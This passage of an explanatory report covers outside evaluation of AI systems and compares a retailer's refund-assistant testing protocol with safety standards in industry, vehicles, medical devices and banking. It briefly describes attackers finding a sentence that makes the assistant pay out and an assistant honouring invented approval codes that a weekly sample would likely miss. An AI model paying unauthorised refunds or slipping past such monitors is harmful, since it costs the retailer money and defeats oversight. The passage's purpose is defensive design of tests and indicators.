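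NPR reports that no law yet mandates third-party evaluations, although Illinois has adopted an annual audit requirement. A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as who has authority to stop a test, but it has the same long delay as a yearly red-team exercise. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law.

People who want better audits disagree about how much the law should demand. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's legislature who backed both laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong requirements can stop companies from testing only for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is done to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Both effects are plausible. A law that guaranteed evaluators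 access and the right to publish, but let them choose the tests, would reduce the problem O'Shaughnessy describes and keep the benefit Bauer-Kahan describes.

### Pay, access and time

Most disputes about outside evaluators concern how much control companies have over the evaluators' work. Evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, and Bauer-Kahan says some have told her they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, compares this with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

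Brundage and colleagues also propose new ways of paying auditors, public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

Ties other than payment can also bias findings. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools by other companies, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. But it has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It has also disclosed that it shares offices with some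 of their staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with company employees. Such disclosures let readers weigh the findings but don't remove the bias.

Complete separation between evaluators and those they assess may be impossible for now. The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Robin Bloomfield, founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, points out that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with those they assess. Using several evaluators with different ties would be more realistic than looking for one with none. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for this, according to Jefferson Public Radio. They also want evaluators to have full control over what they publish and the same access as a company's own safety staff.

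Lack of time is the easiest of these problems to measure. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release. It received four and reduced the scope of its work as a result. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Less time doesn't necessarily reduce the evidence in proportion, but testers need time to learn how to get the best performance from a model, so a rushed test of abilities will tend to make the model look less capable than it is.

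Companies can also narrow what evaluators look at, as OpenAI did when it limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in to one week. Before turning to an outside evaluation's conclusions, readers should therefore check its dates and scope, what access the evaluators had, and whether they controlled the final text.

### Gaps in the retailer's protocol

No frontier audit regime applies to the retailer, and its assistant isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act. The retailer can still use these documents to find weaknesses in its testing protocol. The table compares the documents with its original protocol.

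| What the document asks for | What the retailer has | What it should add |
|---|---|---|
| Planned monitoring in operation (ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework) | Nothing between rounds | Daily signals, with labelled samples for alarms and releases |
| Measurable requirements with justified limits (ETSI) | One overall test score | A limit, sample size and frequency for each important failure |
| An assessment at every model deployment (ETSI) | Rounds on fixed dates only | Tests that start automatically when a model, instruction or permission changes |
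| An account of uncertainty, including AI tools (ETSI) | The LLM judge's raw figure | Confidence intervals and the judge's two error rates |
| Notice that customers are talking to AI (EU AI Act) | No test for it | A check in every round and after every change to the instructions |
| Monitoring and incident reports for high-risk uses (EU AI Act) | No check on whether a new use is high-risk | Legal review before the assistant takes on credit decisions or similar tasks |
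| Findings that expire when their assumptions fail (Brundage and colleagues) | Results that stand until the next round | Written conditions that cancel each approval |
| Independent assessment (Brundage and colleagues) | Its own staff | An outside reviewer who can change the metrics and controls the report |

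## Checking a testing protocol against the safety standards of older industries

Factories, carmakers, medical device makers and banks depended on systems that could do serious harm long before the retailer had an assistant. Their rules don't apply to the assistant, but the people who wrote them had to decide how much evidence is enough and what to do when a system's behavior in use starts to contradict that evidence.

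### Failure rates in industrial control

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that keep industrial equipment safe, such as a controller that shuts a fuel valve when the pressure gets too high. The second edition (IEC, 2010) replaced the 1998 edition. Engineers first analyse what could go wrong in the plant. They then write two kinds of requirement: what the safety function has to do, and how likely it must be to do it (Rausand, *System Reliability Theory*).

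The second kind of requirement leads to a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Pepperl+Fuchs, an industrial sensor maker, lists the bands of failure probability for functions needed at most once a year. Functions needed more often have bands for the probability of failure per hour.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed (at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (needed more often) |
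|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Even the lowest safety integrity level, SIL 1, is hard to demonstrate by testing alone. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system has fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or 34 years. A hundred identical copies could accumulate those hours in about four months, but they would need more than 340 years to demonstrate SIL 4.

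Manufacturers therefore rely on other evidence too. According to ABB, a safety function must also meet requirements on its architecture, such as how many faults it can tolerate, and on its design methods. The numbers mostly concern hardware. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a page on the related standard for machinery, lists the same hourly bands for levels 1 to 3 and describes them as limits on random hardware failures. Software doesn't wear out, so IEC 61508 prescribes development methods for it, which become stricter at higher levels. The 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

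Once the equipment is running, staff test the protection at intervals, because a valve that has jammed open looks normal until someone needs it to close. If a protection breaks silently at a rate of λ per day and staff test it every T days, each break lasts T/2 days on average. The protection is therefore out of order for a share of the time equal to about

λT/2.

Suppose the block on refunds to unapproved accounts breaks about once in 1,000 days, perhaps because of a software update. If the retailer tests the block every 90 days, it will be broken 4.5% of the time. The program that tries to send one dollar every day cuts that to 0.05%. This is the easiest improvement in the protocol, and it is possible because the block is a simple piece of software that either works or doesn't.

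### Safety cases for automated vehicles

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the software changed significantly during that time, the earlier miles might no longer count as evidence.

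Under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, the maker writes a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for every claim. One claim might be that the car stops for pedestrians at night, supported by narrower claims about the cameras, brakes and software, each with its own tests. An assessor checks whether the argument is complete and the evidence supports it. The standard doesn't set a pass mark for road tests.

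The safety case also determines what to monitor. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. Suppose the argument about pedestrians assumes that the car detects 99.9% of them from 60 metres away, but road records show 99%. The claim is false, although nobody has been hurt, and the maker has to fix the car or revise the argument. An ordinary performance chart would show the same drop but not which claim it disproved.

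A European Commission paper for a UN meeting in October 2026 distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading ones, such as near misses, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules. The Commission tested some leading indicators on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance from the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. But crashes are so rare that, on real roads, most cases of following closely will not lead to one. Such indicators are therefore better for tracking whether a fleet is getting riskier than for judging a single journey.

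### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, a UN vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management covering the system's whole life, show that their test environments are credible, monitor performance continuously after deployment and fit vehicles with data recorders. It also reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, but that was too early for UN Regulation No. 185, the version for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. The United Nations' (2026) treaty notice of 30 July gives governments six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

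A companion text, the Global Technical Regulation, also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Each country decides how much of it to adopt. In its analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't write the text into its regulations.

Both texts center on a safety case. The manufacturer must define the operational design domain, which is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the system is meant for, and argue that the system poses no unreasonable risk there. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. Manufacturers report critical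 events promptly, serious events in short-term reports, and trends in periodic reports.

The general requirement is to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, but the draft gave no way to measure this. Two groups objected when NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, invited comments in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a car industry group, called for measurable criteria based on driving scenarios, and the consumer group Consumer Reports (2026) asked how anyone would measure equivalence in practice.

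Consumer Reports wanted independent experts to check safety cases, which could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance replied in effect that regulating a company's internal processes sets no minimum level of safety, and that third-party review is just as subjective. Both have a point, but an outsider who finds a hazard the safety case missed has improved the case, even if the overall verdict remains a matter of judgement.

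The two groups also disagreed about which events manufacturers should report. The Alliance complained that an injury threshold based on "medical attention" could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a car may need towing because of a minor sensor fault. Consumer Reports wanted more detail, including the miles driven, because a crash count means little without them. The retailer similarly needs to know how many refunds it paid, because forty wrong refunds in a week could be a bad or a good result depending on the total.

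The rules are still changing. For the October meeting, the Commission proposed explicitly linking monitoring findings to corrective action and to a review of the vehicle's approval. The United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements had no matching assessment, and vice versa. A retailer could check its own protocol for both faults in an afternoon by matching each requirement to its test and listing any requirements or tests left unmatched.

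### Medical devices that change after approval

Makers of medical software used to risk having to apply to the regulator again whenever they improved an approved product. Since 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

In a plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, test each version on a separate set of scans, and release it only if it detects at least 95% of strokes. An update that meets these conditions needs no new application. Using the software to look for tumours would be a new purpose,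 so the plan couldn't cover it.

This is stricter than a list of triggers for new tests, because the maker commits to a pass mark before it knows what the change will do. The retailer could write a similar plan for changes to its assistant's instructions. Adding the returns policy for a new product would be a planned change, tested with a set number of conversations and a limit on errors. The instruction to honour approval codes gave the assistant a new reason to pay out money, so it would have fallen outside the plan and needed a full test.

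After a device goes on sale, its maker must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, normally within 30 days. These reports are poorly suited to detecting a gradual loss of accuracy, because a doctor may never learn that the software missed something. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, what should trigger a closer look and how organisations respond when performance declines. The request created no new duty. The FDA has monitored devices for decades, yet it was asking much the same questions as the participants in NIST's workshops.

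### Bank models and the exclusion of generative AI

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. From 2011, the main US guidance on controlling these models was a letter called SR 11-7. In April 2026, three banking regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

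Under the new guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it. Validation includes checking whether the design makes sense and comparing the model's outputs with what happened. If the bank urgently needs the model before then, it should limit the model's use or watch it more closely. The bank then monitors the model for as long as it is in use, to check whether changes in products, clients or markets have made it less accurate. A model that no longer performs as expected may need adjusting or rebuilding. The bank should also validate and monitor models it buys, even when the vendor keeps the code secret.

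The guidance also describes "effective challenge", which is critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. The testers who had doubts about OpenAI's GPT-4o update lacked that standing.

The guidance is not binding. The regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank ran the retailer's assistant, the guidance would cover a conventional fraud classifier behind it but not the language model that talks to customers and pays them.

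Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, notes that banks' general duty to manage risk still applies to the excluded systems. The regulators also plan to ask for information about banks' use of such AI. They had not yet done so in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). A vendor who claims that an AI assistant complies with US model-risk guidance is citing a document that doesn't cover the assistant.

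### The pattern these fields share

| | Industrial control | Automated vehicles | Medical devices | Bank models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated hazard | What could go wrong in the plant | Collisions and other dangers within the operating domain | Harm to patients in the intended use | Losses and bad decisions |
| Tolerable rate | A numerical band for each level | No unreasonable risk; no number | Limits specific to each device | Thresholds that the bank sets |
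| Evidence before release | Calculations, design methods, tests | A safety case with simulation, track and road tests | Tests of safety and effectiveness | Validation |
| Indicators in service | Regular tests of the protection, failure records | Safety performance indicators, incident reports | Complaints and injury reports | Comparison of outputs with outcomes |
| Response to bad results | Repair, or stop the equipment | Investigate, report and correct | Report, then correct or recall | Adjust or rebuild the model |

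Only industrial control has general numerical bands for the tolerable rate. The other fields leave the rate to the maker, the bank or a regulator's judgement, so the retailer can reasonably choose its own. But it lacks the connection between the rows. Its original protocol had tests but no stated claim for them to support, and no rule for what to do if a later result contradicted them.

### A safety case for refunds

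Suppose the assistant pays 10,000 refunds a day. The hazard is a refund that the policy doesn't allow. To set a tolerable rate, the retailer can measure how often careful employees make the same mistake, which the vehicle rules can't yet do for careful drivers. If staff check 5,000 refunds that employees paid by hand and find ten that broke the policy, the error rate is one in 500. Because of sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 1,000 to one in 270, but one in 500 is a defensible limit. It would allow the assistant 20 wrong refunds a day.

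The retailer then needs evidence before release. For this limit, the rule of three suggests requiring 1,500 refunds without a violation, but an assistant that breaks the policy once in 1,000 refunds, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of passing. Allowing up to 12 violations in 9,700 refunds keeps the confidence at 95% and raises that assistant's chance of passing to about 82%. At two minutes each, checking 9,700 refunds takes more than 320 hours. The retailer can spread these checks over the stages of a small release, with a low refund limit at first.

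The safety case divides the overall claim into parts that different evidence can support.

| Claim | Evidence before release | Indicator in use | Response if the indicator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one refund in 500 breaks the policy | 9,700 checked refunds, at most 12 violations | Six or more violations in a weekly sample of 1,000 | Staff approve every refund |
| Every refund has a reason that the records support | Conversations with false claims and invented codes | Any refund that cites a code no employee issued | The tool stops refunds of that type |
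| Money goes only to the card used for the purchase | Attempts to pay other accounts | The daily one-dollar test succeeds | The tool stops all payments |
| The assistant handles only the cases it was tested on | Requests just outside the limits | Any refund above $500 or in an untested language | Those requests go to staff |

The weekly threshold of six violations allows for chance variation. An assistant exactly at the limit would average two violations in 1,000 refunds and would reach six in fewer than 2% of weeks. If its error rate rose to 1%, a weekly sample would reach the threshold about 93% of the time.

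That sample would probably have missed the invented approval codes. They added about 24 bad refunds a day. If the assistant otherwise broke the policy once in 1,000 refunds, the weekly sample would have had only about a 13% chance of including at least six bad refunds. The indicator on the second claim would have failed at the first refund with an invented code, because it compares each code with a list of codes that employees have issued. Writing out the claims leads someone to think of that comparison.

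The responses also need a safe fallback. An automated car that can't continue is supposed to stop in a way that minimises risk. For refunds, the equivalent is to hold the payment and pass the customer to a person. This is easier than stopping a car on a motorway, but it works only if enough staff are available. If the assistant normally pays 10,000 refunds a day and staff can approve only 500, most customers will wait, so the retailer should decide in advance which refunds come first.

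### Where the analogy breaks down

Unlike a pressure valve, a general-purpose AI model can answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Nobody can list all its uses, so nobody can list all its hazards either. A carmaker can limit a driving system to dry motorways below 60 miles an hour, but the lack of such limits is a large part of what the developer of a general model is selling.

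The design of a deployed AI system is also unstable. Suppliers may replace a model within months or change the servers without notice, and failure-free hours are evidence about the version that ran for those hours. There is also no agreed acceptable failure rate. Human drivers have a record of deaths per mile, but no comparable figure exists for bad advice, and even the UN's vehicle experts haven't set a pass mark based on human drivers.

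The failure bands were never meant to cover attackers, who, unlike random hardware faults, can choose the moment when they will do most damage. A fraudster who finds a sentence that makes the assistant pay will use it again and tell others, so a failure rate of one in a million can become one in ten overnight. Every copy of the assistant also has the same weakness. Vehicle regulators face a similar problem, since one software fault can affect a whole fleet. The Commission's October proposals include a recovery plan for such failures.

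Vehicles are becoming more like AI models in other ways. Japan submitted a paper to the same meeting on end-to-end driving systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. The paper listed concerns about limited visibility into how such systems decide and the difficulty of reproducing failures and finding their causes. A safety case that relies on separate arguments for perception and planning is hard to write when one model does both. So the older industries don't have a finished solution that AI developers can adopt.

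The best reply is that the retailer wants to show that one application pays refunds correctly, not that a general-purpose model is safe, and it can put bounds on this narrower task. It knows which orders exist, what its policy permits and what each mistake costs. It can fix the model version for as long as the supplier allows, and treat a forced replacement as a new product. It can cap the damage from an attacker by limiting the amount, destination and number of payments.

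This reply is sound if something other than the model enforces the bounds. An instruction to discuss only refunds narrows what the assistant is meant to do, but the model can still give a customer dangerous advice about rewiring a kettle. The refund case provides no evidence about that risk, so the retailer would need a separate claim that the assistant refuses or hands over such questions, with its own tests and indicator. That claim will be weaker because customers can ask about anything.

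Limiting the application also doesn't help the model's developer, who has to consider every customer's use and the misuse that none of them intends. A developer can still write a safety case for one severe hazard at a time, such as help with a cyberattack, and OpenAI has proposed this kind of documentation for training. But the developer can't use a tolerable rate from another industry or assume a stable design, so more of its argument will rest on judgement, and independent reviewers will matter more to it than to the retailer.
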